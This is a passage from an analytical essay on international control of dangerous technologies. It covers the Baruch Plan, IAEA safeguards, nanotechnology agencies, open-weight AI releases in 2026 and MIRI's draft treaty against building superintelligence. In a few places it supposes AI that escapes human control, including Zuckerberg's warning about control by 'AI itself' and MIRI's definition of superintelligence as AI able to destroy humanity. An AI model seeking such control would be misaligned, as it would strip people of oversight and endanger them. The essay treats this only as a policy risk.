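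Baruch's main addition was punishment. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report relied more on openness and cooperation than on prompt penalties, and Lilienthal conceded that the scheme was only a warning device. The consultants estimated that a country that seized the Authority's plants would need about a year to build a threatening number of bombs, which would give other countries time to respond, by war if necessary. Baruch put the warning at three months to a year and thought it nearly worthless without a penalty agreed in advance. He wanted guaranteed punishment for listed offences, such as possessing a bomb, with no permanent member of the Security Council able to veto it.

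Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the penalties, apparently because they thought them politically unworkable at the time. The veto clause also reversed the Americans' earlier position. They had insisted on a veto when helping to write the UN Charter because they did not want others to order their troops into action. It is unclear how much the clause would have added. Punishing the Soviet Union would have meant war with a great power, and countries willing to fight that war could have invoked the Charter's right of self-defence if the Soviet Union attacked.

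### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, presented a different plan five days later. Countries would first sign a convention outlawing atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months. Committees would meanwhile work out how to supervise the ban. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

The two plans put disarmament and control in opposite orders, and each would have left one side exposed during the transition. Gromyko's plan required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone had agreed on inspectors. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans never specified when they would hand them over.

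Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". The Soviet government would allow periodic inspections of declared plants but refused resident inspectors, and it offered almost nothing on undeclared plants. In December 1946 the Commission approved a report that largely followed the American plan, with ten votes in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed the Commission's reports in the Security Council in 1948. That autumn the General Assembly endorsed the plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but its resolution was not binding. By the time the talks ended in November 1949, the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

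### Why the plan failed

One view is that the Soviet government never meant to agree. According to OSTI's *international control*, part of an official American history, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told an aide to Baruch that his country wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". The Soviet Union also had a large atomic programme.

Wu puts more of the blame on the Americans. They tried to design a system that nobody could evade, and gave little thought to what the Soviet Union could accept. Some also expected their monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, guessed that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, although two scientific advisers had said three or four. The Americans also tested bombs at Bikini atoll less than a month after Baruch's speech, which probably made agreement harder. Wu cites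 Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official, who thought the fight over the veto let the Soviet Union oppose the plan without having to argue about control itself. In 1947 the Soviet delegation proposed letting the control body make some decisions by majority vote, and Wu suggests that the United States missed a chance to explore the offer.

The plan would probably have failed even without Baruch's clause on the veto. It would still have sent foreign inspectors across the Soviet Union, which was hiding how badly the war had weakened it. The United States had sent most of its army home and was relying on the bomb. A more patient American offer might have made some progress on procedure, but it's hard to see what would have persuaded the Soviet government, three years from its own bomb, to let an outside body own its reactors.

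The ten votes in favour are also weaker evidence than they look, because most of the countries that cast them had no prospect of building a bomb soon and so gave up little by supporting the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from the period that radical schemes like this can attract broad support that is "tenuous and cynical".

### The IAEA

In 1957 governments settled for an inspecting agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal. It owns no mines or power stations. Its statute requires it to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to check that the material and equipment under its safeguards serve no military purpose. States admit inspectors under separate safeguards agreements, not as a condition of membership. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires most countries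 to sign such an agreement.

Safeguards resemble a financial audit. The operator of a plant keeps accounts of its nuclear material, the state reports them to the IAEA, and inspectors compare them with what they can count, weigh and measure. For any period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg at the end. If it finds only 107 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Seals and cameras help monitor the material between inspectors' visits.

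The method gets weaker as plants get larger. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, without any theft. The audit also covers only material that inspectors know about, which is why the IAEA sought wider powers after the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991.

Member states pay for the agency. Its regular budget has recently been roughly €400 million a year, and each state's share depends largely on its wealth. The United States pays about a quarter. Some states also give money for particular projects.

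If inspectors find a breach, they report it through the Director General to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can find a state in non-compliance by majority vote, with no veto, and must then report it to the Security Council. The Board can also cut off IAEA assistance. Only the Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force, and its five permanent members can veto either. The Board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. In 2011 the Board reported Syria over a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed. Russia and China had voted against the referral, and the Council took no action.

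The IAEA therefore has more independence in finding a breach than in punishing one. People also disagree about whether its bargain, which gives states peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up weapons, does more harm than good. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) notes that most scholars favour some system of this kind, but that critics think the technology led some states to build bombs.

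### Agencies for nanotechnology

Sixty years after Baruch, writers on nanotechnology revived both designs. Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer who had started satellite businesses, proposed an operating agency called IntelRep in a lecture printed in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* (Vita-More, Rothblatt and Blumberg, 2006). A treaty would give IntelRep the exclusive right to produce machines that copy themselves. Every country would receive a small share for joining and could buy more. Rothblatt imagined the United States buying 20% to 30%.

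IntelRep would sell its products to members, which would resell them at home. In return, members would let it monitor their nanotechnology companies and would prosecute anyone who built replicators independently. Laboratories on different continents would compete with one another to keep the monopoly from becoming complacent. Rothblatt suggested that if the exclusive rights were worth $100 billion, a sale of shares could pay for all of this.

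Rothblatt's model was Intelsat, the treaty organisation that ran communications satellites. IntelRep would offer states a commercial reason to join, which may be more persuasive than appealing to their common safety. But a private competitor launched its own international satellite in 1988, and Intelsat itself became a private company in 2001. Unlike an unauthorised satellite, which was mainly a commercial problem, an unauthorised replicator could be a catastrophe. Rothblatt also wanted the profit motive to make IntelRep's managers more willing to take risks, which seems an odd aim for the only legal producer of a dangerous technology.

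Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, preferred inspection and extended it to biotechnology and AI. Like Vandermolen, he rejected a ban as unworkable, and he thought that professional codes could do little more than delay the dangers. His agencies would monitor research worldwide, and a violation could lead to anything from economic sanctions to military force. He cited a proposal by the biologist George Church to register all DNA synthesisers with an international authority and sell them only to approved laboratories.

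Hughes acknowledged weaknesses in the proposal. He blamed the trouble with Iraq, Iran and North Korea partly on the UN's inability to back its inspectors with enough pressure. He also said that dangerous work in biology or nanotechnology could be done in a laboratory so small that inspectors might miss it, even with the right to go anywhere at any time. He thought the idea of a "facility" was irrelevant to AI, so the agency would have to monitor the world's computer networks for dangerous AI, which would be much more intrusive than anything the IAEA does.

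### Three models for AI

Proposals for an international AI agency tend to be modelled on an existing organisation. In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The agency could inspect systems above some threshold of capability or computing power, require audits of them and restrict how developers deployed them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty on superintelligence also includes an agency.

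Others model their proposals on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund and run together. In the milder versions, a shared laboratory would do safety research or build AI for the public good alongside the companies. In a stronger version, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, a multinational consortium would be the only body allowed to build the most advanced systems. This version is much closer to the Acheson–Lilienthal plan than to CERN, which has no power to stop others from building accelerators.

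In 2023 a third group, of scholars including Trager, proposed an agency for civilian AI modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization. The aviation body sets safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and countries can refuse entry to airlines from states that supervise them badly. The AI agency would certify governments, and participating countries would restrict trade in AI products and specialised chips with countries whose governments were uncertified. Because the penalty would be lost trade, it would not need the Security Council's approval, but it would work only if the countries that control the important markets and chip supplies took part.

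### What exists in late 2026

No agency yet has the power to inspect AI developers worldwide or to run frontier AI development. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. The panel summarises research in an annual report and does not prescribe policy. It deals only with non-military AI and cannot compel companies to give it information. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

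The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, companies and researchers. The Assembly scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue can help governments find points of agreement, but it cannot make binding rules.

Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on 23 September 2026. Unlike the panel and the Dialogue, the Council can impose legal duties on every UN member, though it does not do so by holding a briefing.

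China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Chinese officials presented it as a way to coordinate standards and share the benefits of AI, particularly with poorer countries. The announced plan gave it no inspectors and no authority to restrict AI models. China may gain influence from hosting it, but the organisation would do little to restrain a race unless its members later gave it those powers.

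### Whether great powers would accept an agency

An agency needs the consent of the countries it most needs to restrain. Trager concludes that arms control generally does not happen when it would limit the power of the powerful, and AI provides some recent evidence for this. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

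*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, treats the failure of the Baruch Plan as a lesson in how strongly countries resist giving up sovereignty. It describes the loss of sovereignty in arms control as largely symbolic and recommends agreements that make this loss politically easier to accept. Calling the loss largely symbolic seems too optimistic, since inspectors in the Soviet Union would have learned militarily valuable information. An AI inspector might also learn enough about a company's methods to help a rival.

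Trager suggests, for autonomous weapons, letting a small number of states develop the technology and giving security guarantees to those that go without. The permitted states would have an interest in stopping others from developing it. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) similarly suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Both ideas are easier to negotiate than the Baruch Plan, but they mainly restrain latecomers. They do not address the danger if it comes from a race between the leading states, which they exempt.

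### Whether an agency could act in time

By December 2021, governments had discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for eight years. They had found almost no common ground and barely managed to agree on ten more days of talks in 2022. In *Global Geoethical Implementation of Nanofactory Production*, Treder (2006) thought that agreements on nanotechnology had to be in place before the technology arrived, and feared that the institutions would take longer to build than the machines.

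Trager proposes standing institutions that can deal with new technologies as they appear, so that governments do not start from nothing each time. Rothblatt hoped that a treaty could take effect with a few signatures and that other countries would quickly follow. These measures would save some time, but a permanent forum is not enough. The autonomous weapons talks took place under a standing convention and still stalled because governments disagreed. An agency would need staff, money and the authority to change technical rules without a new treaty, and governments would have to grant all of these before knowing how the agency would use them.

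### Who would control the agency

Gromyko warned in the 1940s that an agency with control over atomic energy would interfere in countries' internal affairs and eventually act arbitrarily. The Commission's plan addressed some of these concerns by having the agency hold plants and materials in trust for all member states, under a treaty that would limit what it could do with them. The treaty would also spread plants and stockpiles between countries, so that no state could gain a military advantage by seizing those on its territory. Inspectors would need a warrant or special consent for certain searches.

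These safeguards suit an inspecting agency for AI fairly well, since courts can limit where inspectors go and what they may disclose. They suit an operating agency less well, because a country that seized one of several uranium plants would have only part of the stock, while anyone who copied a trained model would have the whole model. Whoever directed a superintelligence might also be able to ignore the treaty meant to limit them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil raised a similar problem in his response to Rothblatt. He supported her agency because he thought the world would eventually need self-replicating defences against hostile replicators, but warned that someone could turn those defences into a weapon.

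Defenders can reply that if someone is going to build superintelligence, a body answerable to many governments might be safer than one company or one state. That is a good argument against letting the race continue, but it assumes that the member states could control the agency. Voting by shares, for example, could leave a few rich countries in charge.

### What an agency would count

The IAEA can keep accounts of plutonium and uranium because they are physical materials, so a kilogram that leaves one store has to be somewhere else. AI models can't be accounted for in this way, because a developer can copy one and still have the original. Better training methods also let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power.

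Most proposals for inspection therefore count chips, or the total arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. This is more practical than Hughes expected in 2007, because training a frontier model now takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Nuclear history also suggests that inspection can work even when the raw material is common. Uranium turned out to be more widespread than the consultants thought, but inspectors can still concentrate on the relatively few plants that enrich it or separate plutonium.

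Chips are still a weaker basis for control than enriched uranium. Uranium has few uses, and an inspector can measure how close it is to weapons grade. The same chip can train a dangerous model or a harmless one, so an agency would also need to know how the chips were being used. It would have to lower its FLOP threshold as methods improved, which would bring more companies and universities under inspection each time.

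## Giving the technology to everyone at once

Supporters of broad distribution would hand out a technology early instead of trying to contain it as it becomes easier to build.

Supporters of broad distribution argue that the most dangerous time is when one party has the technology, or is about to get it, and the others do not. That party could dictate terms, and the others might attack before it is ready. Fear of this situation, they say, makes each rival hurry and work in secret. If all of them expected to receive the technology together, none would gain by coming first or suffer for coming second. Once they all had it, anyone who considered attacking would face equally well-armed opponents.

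The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a volunteer think tank that Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded in 2002, was very worried about sole possession of molecular manufacturing. The founders told Cascio (2006), in *Revolution in a Box*, that even a medium-sized country would become a superpower if it alone had the technology. They expected accelerating arms races and pre-emptive strikes as a result.

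### What the leader shares

The argument combines two separate claims, that sharing removes the motive to race and that the holders will then deter one another. Whether either is true depends partly on what the leader shares.

| What the leader shares | Does it weaken the motive to race? | Could recipients deter an attacker? | Can the leader take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, such as designs and methods | Yes, for recipients with the means to use it | Yes, once they have built weapons of their own | No |
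| A tool with built-in limits | Yes, for those who mainly want peaceful uses | No, if the limits rule out weapons | Perhaps, if the leader can disable it remotely |
| The benefits alone, such as electricity or medicines | Yes, for those who trust the supply to continue | No | Yes, by stopping the supply |

A poor country that receives free electricity or a restricted tool has less reason to run its own programme. But a state that fears attack gains little from either, because the leader in the race still has the unrestricted technology. Sharing the knowledge behind the technology could reassure that state, but it would also equip any recipient that wanted to attack.

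Partial sharing may not remove the incentive to race. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each side gets 3 from mutual restraint, so racing is still the better choice if sharing lowers the lone racer's payoff only from 5 to 4. The shared version of the technology has to be close enough to the leader's own to bring that payoff below 3.

### Bohr's open world

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned of the American and British bomb project when he reached England. In July 1944 he sent President Roosevelt a memorandum on how to avoid an arms race after the war. He made it public in 1950, along with two later memoranda, in his *Open Letter to the United Nations*.

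Bohr expected the weapons to become easier to produce, so that any country with a large industry could soon make them. The leader's advantage would be temporary, and "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh it. Rivals would prepare in secret unless they could see one another's work. But no country would open its factories and military plans to foreigners without a guarantee of common security, so Bohr wanted governments to agree on openness and security together. By March 1945 he was asking for universal access to scientific discoveries and international control over every major technical enterprise, civilian or military.

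The openness Bohr proposed would mainly have changed what each side knew about the others, and he did not propose handing out bombs. In a 1964 passage that the newsletter writer johnw quotes, Robert Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr valued privacy but thought that anything that might threaten the world's security had to be open to the world. Albert Einstein was more cautious about sharing the knowledge. Time reported that he opposed giving the secret of the bomb to either the United Nations or the Soviet Union, and wanted a world government to hold it.

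Bohr thought that the leading country had to make the first offer, and make it early, since it had the most valuable information to share. If it waited until its preparations were far advanced, the offer would look like an attempt at coercion. Roosevelt met Bohr in August 1944 but agreed with Churchill in September to keep the project secret and make sure that Bohr leaked nothing. The Americans made their offer in 1946, when they already had bombs, and Gromyko responded much as Bohr had feared.

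In 1948 Bohr urged the United States to propose full mutual openness at once. He argued that the offer would do good even if other countries refused it, because refusing would amount to admitting that they lacked confidence in their own cause. This seems too hopeful. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the two powers let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The Soviet government refused, calling the plan a cover for spying, and seems to have suffered little for it. Openness would also have required unequal changes from the two sides, since, as Bohr acknowledged, countries that had developed in seclusion would have to change more than others. Soviet physicists could not read his letter in Russian until October 1985, according to *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"* (Suvorov, 1985).

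The best evidence for Bohr's view comes from the years just after that. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel credits Evgeny Velikhov, Mikhail Gorbachev's adviser, with opening Soviet nuclear weapons and missile-defence programmes to foreign scrutiny between 1986 and 1989. Von Hippel thinks this helped end the nuclear arms race. But by then Gorbachev wanted the race to end, and each side had tens of thousands of warheads. Openness may have helped two willing governments trust each other, but Bohr hoped it would do more than that for unwilling ones.

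### Atoms for Peace and India's test

Eisenhower had tried sharing the benefits of nuclear technology before he tried openness. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, he said that other countries would eventually learn how to make nuclear weapons. He proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. This would also leave the nuclear powers with less material for bombs.

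The programme to share benefits came to share knowledge and tools as well. The agency never became an important store of material, and the United States instead made separate agreements with dozens of countries, offering them research reactors, fuel and training. At a conference in Geneva in 1955, governments published much formerly secret research, including the chemistry of separating plutonium from used reactor fuel.

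India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked the reactor. Indian engineers had used published chemistry to build their own plant for separating the plutonium. The government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied that it had broken any promise. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed a group to restrict what they sold.

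Critics of Atoms for Peace usually begin with this case, and it does show that a promise alone doesn't limit what a recipient can do. Defenders can reply that India had founded its atomic energy commission in 1948, five years before the speech, and that most countries that received reactors never built a bomb. India also feared China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested its own bomb two years later, and cheap isotopes and electricity could not ease that fear.

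### A restricted nanofactory for every nation

CRN hoped to build the missing limits into the machine. Its founders wanted a single international programme to develop the first "nanofactory", a machine that makes products from molecules, and then distribute nanofactories worldwide. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003), Phoenix and Treder argued that a second, independent programme would be easier and more dangerous than the first. If everyone could have a safe nanofactory, fewer people would want to start another programme. Phoenix described the plan as "giving up some control in order to retain some control" in the Federation of American Scientists' *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003).

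The machine would be about the size of a microwave oven and would be able to make copies of itself, but it would have several locks:

- It would ask a central controller for permission before making anything, and would reject any design without the right cryptographic signature.
- It would stay connected to the controller, which would know where it was and could disable it remotely. If someone cut the connection, the factory would permanently disable itself.
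- Most designers would work with blocks about 1,000 atoms wide, enough to hold a motor or a computer. The blocks would be too large for the molecular work needed to build a new factory.

Vandermolen, whose plan borrowed from CRN's, wanted nanofactories to destroy themselves if anyone tampered with them. He admitted that this would leave many of them broken, but they would be cheap to replace.

Phoenix and Treder thought that engineers could make these controls "virtually unbreakable", but a single successful hack might defeat the plan. A hacker who got a factory to make an unapproved product could have it make a factory with no locks. Phoenix and Treder cited an estimate that a tabletop factory could copy itself in an hour, so one unlocked machine could become 1,024 in ten hours and more than 16 million in a day, given enough material and power. The controller could still shut down the approved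 machines, but not the unlocked copies. Cascio pointed out that copy protection stops ordinary people from duplicating films but does little to stop professional pirates. Phoenix and Treder replied that it was too early to dismiss all central regulation as ineffective.

The plan also leaves one party dominant. The machines would not make forbidden weapons, so their owners could not use the machines to deter anyone. Whoever ran the controller could cut off a country's production, and Vandermolen saw access to the factories as leverage over uncooperative governments. A state that distrusted the controller would still have a reason to develop its own machine.

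CRN called for a global administration to manage molecular nanotechnology. According to KurzweilAI's *CRN Calls for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), the group thought this might take twenty years to set up. Phoenix thought the technology might arrive in ten years. It still hasn't arrived, so nobody has been able to test the proposed safeguards.

The founders did not want governments to let unrestricted machines spread. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, Treder (2005) doubted that such a world would settle into a Cold War-style balance, because a neighbour could produce a new arsenal overnight. But the founders were less certain how much harm extra owners would do. They told Cascio that there would be a substantial danger of disastrous abuse even if only a thousand people or groups had the machines, and that a million might not be much worse.

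That depends on whether one counts the chance of any disaster or the number of disasters. Suppose each owner has a 1% chance of causing a disaster (the numbers here are invented). With a thousand owners, at least one disaster is already almost certain, so adding owners hardly changes that chance. But the expected number of disasters rises from 10 with a thousand owners to 10,000 with a million. The founders' point holds if the first disaster would ruin everything, but not if people could survive a few.

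### Waltz and Sagan on more nuclear states

The best-known case for letting weapons spread is *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), by the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz. He argued that leaders start conventional wars because they can hope to win with bearable losses, but that they can't hope for this when the enemy might destroy even a few of their cities. In his view, a small nuclear force is enough to deter them, as long as an attacker can't be sure of destroying all of it. Waltz therefore expected new nuclear states to become more cautious, as the United States and the Soviet Union had.

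Waltz argued that states with nuclear weapons deter one another, but he preferred a gradual spread of the weapons to either a rapid spread or none, because it would give states time to learn to live with them. His argument therefore supports broad distribution less than people sometimes assume.

Scott Sagan, who later co-wrote a book with Waltz debating the issue, objected that Waltz treated each state as a single rational actor. In practice, large organisations with their own routines and interests look after the weapons. Officers may favour a preventive war while their side is ahead, or fail to protect their forces from a surprise attack. Accidents also happen in any complicated system in which one fault can quickly cause another.

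Sagan found many near misses in American records. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm ordering nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them.

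Waltz replied that new nuclear states would have small, simple forces that were easier to control, and that no such accident had ever led to war. Sagan thought that new nuclear states might have less money for safety devices and less stable governments than the United States.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much safer each holder would have to become for Waltz to be right. Suppose each holder independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophic accident every year. With nine holders, the present number of nuclear states, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years is about 36%. With 30 holders, it is about 78%. The yearly risk for each holder would have to fall by 70% for 30 holders to be as safe as nine. Fear of retaliation probably makes leaders more careful about starting wars, but it's less clear that it would reduce accidents by nearly that much.

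### OpenAI's founding promise

OpenAI's founders applied the argument for broad distribution to AI when they started the organisation as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. They wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", and said they would encourage their researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Elon Musk, one of the founders, argued at the time that if everybody had the powers of AI, no small group could use them to dominate.

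OpenAI soon narrowed its promise. In a January 2016 email that OpenAI published in 2024, Sutskever told the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they came closer to building AI. He wrote that everyone should benefit from the results, but that it was fine not to share the science. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for almost nine months because it feared misuse. In 2023 it released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size or training methods, citing safety and competition.

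OpenAI has since published the weights of some smaller models, but people can use its leading ones only on its terms. Sharing the benefits may well be safer than sharing the science, but it gives up the check that Musk had in mind and leaves a large reward for the company that develops the technology first.

### The case for open weights in 2026

The argument for distributing AI is now mostly about open-weight models. Developers often train limits into a model before they release it, but anyone who downloads its weights (the learned parameters) can train them out. An open-weight model is therefore closer to shared knowledge than to CRN's locked nanofactory.

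On 24 July 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia published a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Twenty-five companies signed it (The National, *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open AI models*, 2026). Meta and Palantir also signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026), though OpenAI later backed the letter (Semafor, *Tech leaders back open-source AI*, 2026).

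The signatories argued that researchers everywhere can inspect open weights and find their flaws, whereas closed models create "single points of failure" (Asianet Newsable, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Debut X Post*). They also wanted customers to be able to adapt models and keep control of their own data. They conceded that people can modify released weights in ways that are "difficult to trace or reverse" (HotHardware, *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Uses X Debut To Push Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). In response, they proposed giving defenders more resources and asked for wider access to computing power, shared datasets and evaluation tools (The Tribune, *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI*).

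Mark Zuckerberg made the fuller argument about power on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, where he asked whether a few institutions would control superintelligence or it would empower everyone. He warned that control by a few people, companies or governments, or by "AI itself", would leave everyone else worse off, Chan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*. Zuckerberg proposed a balance of power that favours individuals as the basis for dealing with AI's risks.

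The same day, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Meta had made it by distillation, training it on the outputs of its strongest model, Muse Spark 1.2. Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC* reported that Meta planned to release the larger model's weights within weeks. Zuckerberg also promised to let Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*.

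The July attack on Hugging Face gives some support to the argument that broad distribution helps defenders. Business Standard reported that the company had to use a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. But the makers of closed models could have solved this by giving trusted defenders fuller access. Attackers can download the same open model, and nobody can recall it if its dangers become clear later.

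Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was one of "human replacement and disempowerment". He wants governments to arrange a pause and favours AI tools that people can control. His objection applies to any plan to balance one superintelligence against another, because owners who couldn't control their own systems could hardly check one another.

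Neither Huang nor Zuckerberg is proposing to end the race. The July letter presents open weights as a way for the United States to lead. Zuckerberg asked the country and its allies to build energy and computing infrastructure faster, and Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reported that he wants to keep export controls on advanced chips to slow China down. A Chinese company could download Meta's weights, but it would have fewer chips to run them or train a successor. If the controls worked, coming first would still bring a large advantage.

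### Who gains from each position

All the main companies in this dispute have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to makers of both open and closed models, and Huang told Axios that wider use of capable models increases demand for them. Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in one quarter, PPC Land calculated, and does not depend on selling access to models. It can give them away and make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to charge for theirs. The word "advertising" does not appear in Zuckerberg's essay. Cloud companies such as Microsoft can rent out computers to run any model.

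OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in opposing open-weight models, which are usually cheaper than the closed models they sell access to. Their warnings about misuse would also protect their prices. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot can use open weights to win customers abroad who might not trust a service hosted in China. Each company's view of the danger tends to suit its business, though this doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

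### Giving up a lead

The leader has to give up its advantage before it can know how the others will use the technology. Suppose a leader that keeps its technology gets a payoff of 5 if it stays ahead and 1 if its rivals catch up. If it shares, it gets 3 when the recipients behave well and 0 when they turn the technology against it. A leader that is 90% sure the recipients will behave well can expect 2.7 from sharing, which is better than keeping the technology only if the chance of its rivals catching up is above 57.5%. If the leader is only 50% sure, that chance has to be above 87.5%.

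Leaders therefore have the most reason to share when they expect to lose their lead anyway. Bohr correctly thought that the American lead would be short, but General Groves expected it to last 20 years, which would have left little reason to give it up. By the time a leader sees its rivals catching up, it has less to offer them. Phoenix saw a similar problem with nanotechnology, since a country with a well-established programme would be less likely to join an international one.

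A leader could reduce its risk by sharing in stages and watching what the recipients do. But that would prolong its lead, which broad distribution is supposed to eliminate. The leader also couldn't take back knowledge or model weights it had already released.

The behaviour of AI companies roughly fits this calculation. Meta returned to open weights after struggling to keep up with its rivals, and the Chinese companies that publish their strongest models are also trying to catch up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have a larger lead to lose, don't release the weights of their best models.

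## A binding treaty

The leader of a race has little reason to give up its advantage first, because it can't be sure what the others will do. A treaty is meant to solve this problem by having rivals accept limits together.

Unlike a simple promise, a binding treaty defines prohibited conduct precisely enough for others to recognise a breach. It gives every party duties, though not always the same ones, and sets out how the parties will check on one another and what may happen to one that cheats. No court can force a great power to comply, so "binding" mostly means that a breach is a legal wrong, which can entitle the other parties to suspend their own obligations.

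Some treaties lack one of these parts. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has no inspectors. Negotiators may also leave out whatever they can't check. The test ban of 1963 allowed underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty capping those tests at 150 kilotons. Because they set a specific limit, they didn't have to argue about what counted as a large bomb.

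### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and two other bargains

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) divides its members into two groups. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but had to promise not to help others get them. All other members gave up the right to build a bomb and agreed to IAEA safeguards. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member promised to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

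Countries without the bomb also gained some security, since many of their neighbours made the same promise. The NPT now has 191 parties, and people generally credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Many members complain that the five have not kept their promise on disarmament. China and France did not join until 1992, so the treaty operated for 22 years without two of the powers it favoured.

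The chemical weapons and ozone treaties made different bargains.

| Treaty | What it banned | Who was exempted or paid | Length of negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Acquiring nuclear weapons, for all members but five | The five kept their weapons; the others were offered peaceful technology | About three years from the first American draft |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons | No country was exempt; owners had to pay to destroy their own stocks, though Russia received foreign help | About 12 years from the first working group |
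| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Making and using ozone-destroying chemicals, with partial cuts at first and near-total bans later | Developing countries got ten extra years and, from 1991, money from richer members | About nine months, after an outline convention in 1985 |

The Montreal talks went fastest, under favourable conditions. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and some expected to sell the substitutes. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. A treaty on superintelligence would cover a similarly concentrated industry, but its companies would have no obvious substitute to sell.

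### MIRI's proposed agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty stricter than any of these. They released the draft in November 2025 and published a version in conference proceedings in 2026. The treaty's 15 articles would stop everyone from building superintelligence until people knew how to do it safely, which might take decades.

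Article I forbids members from developing superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI has this ability, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence.

#### Who decides

Under Article III, an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Each could veto any decision. An agency called the Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. Its director-general could change the technical limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Under Article XIV, the Council could amend the agreement for all members, and those outside the Council could only make recommendations.

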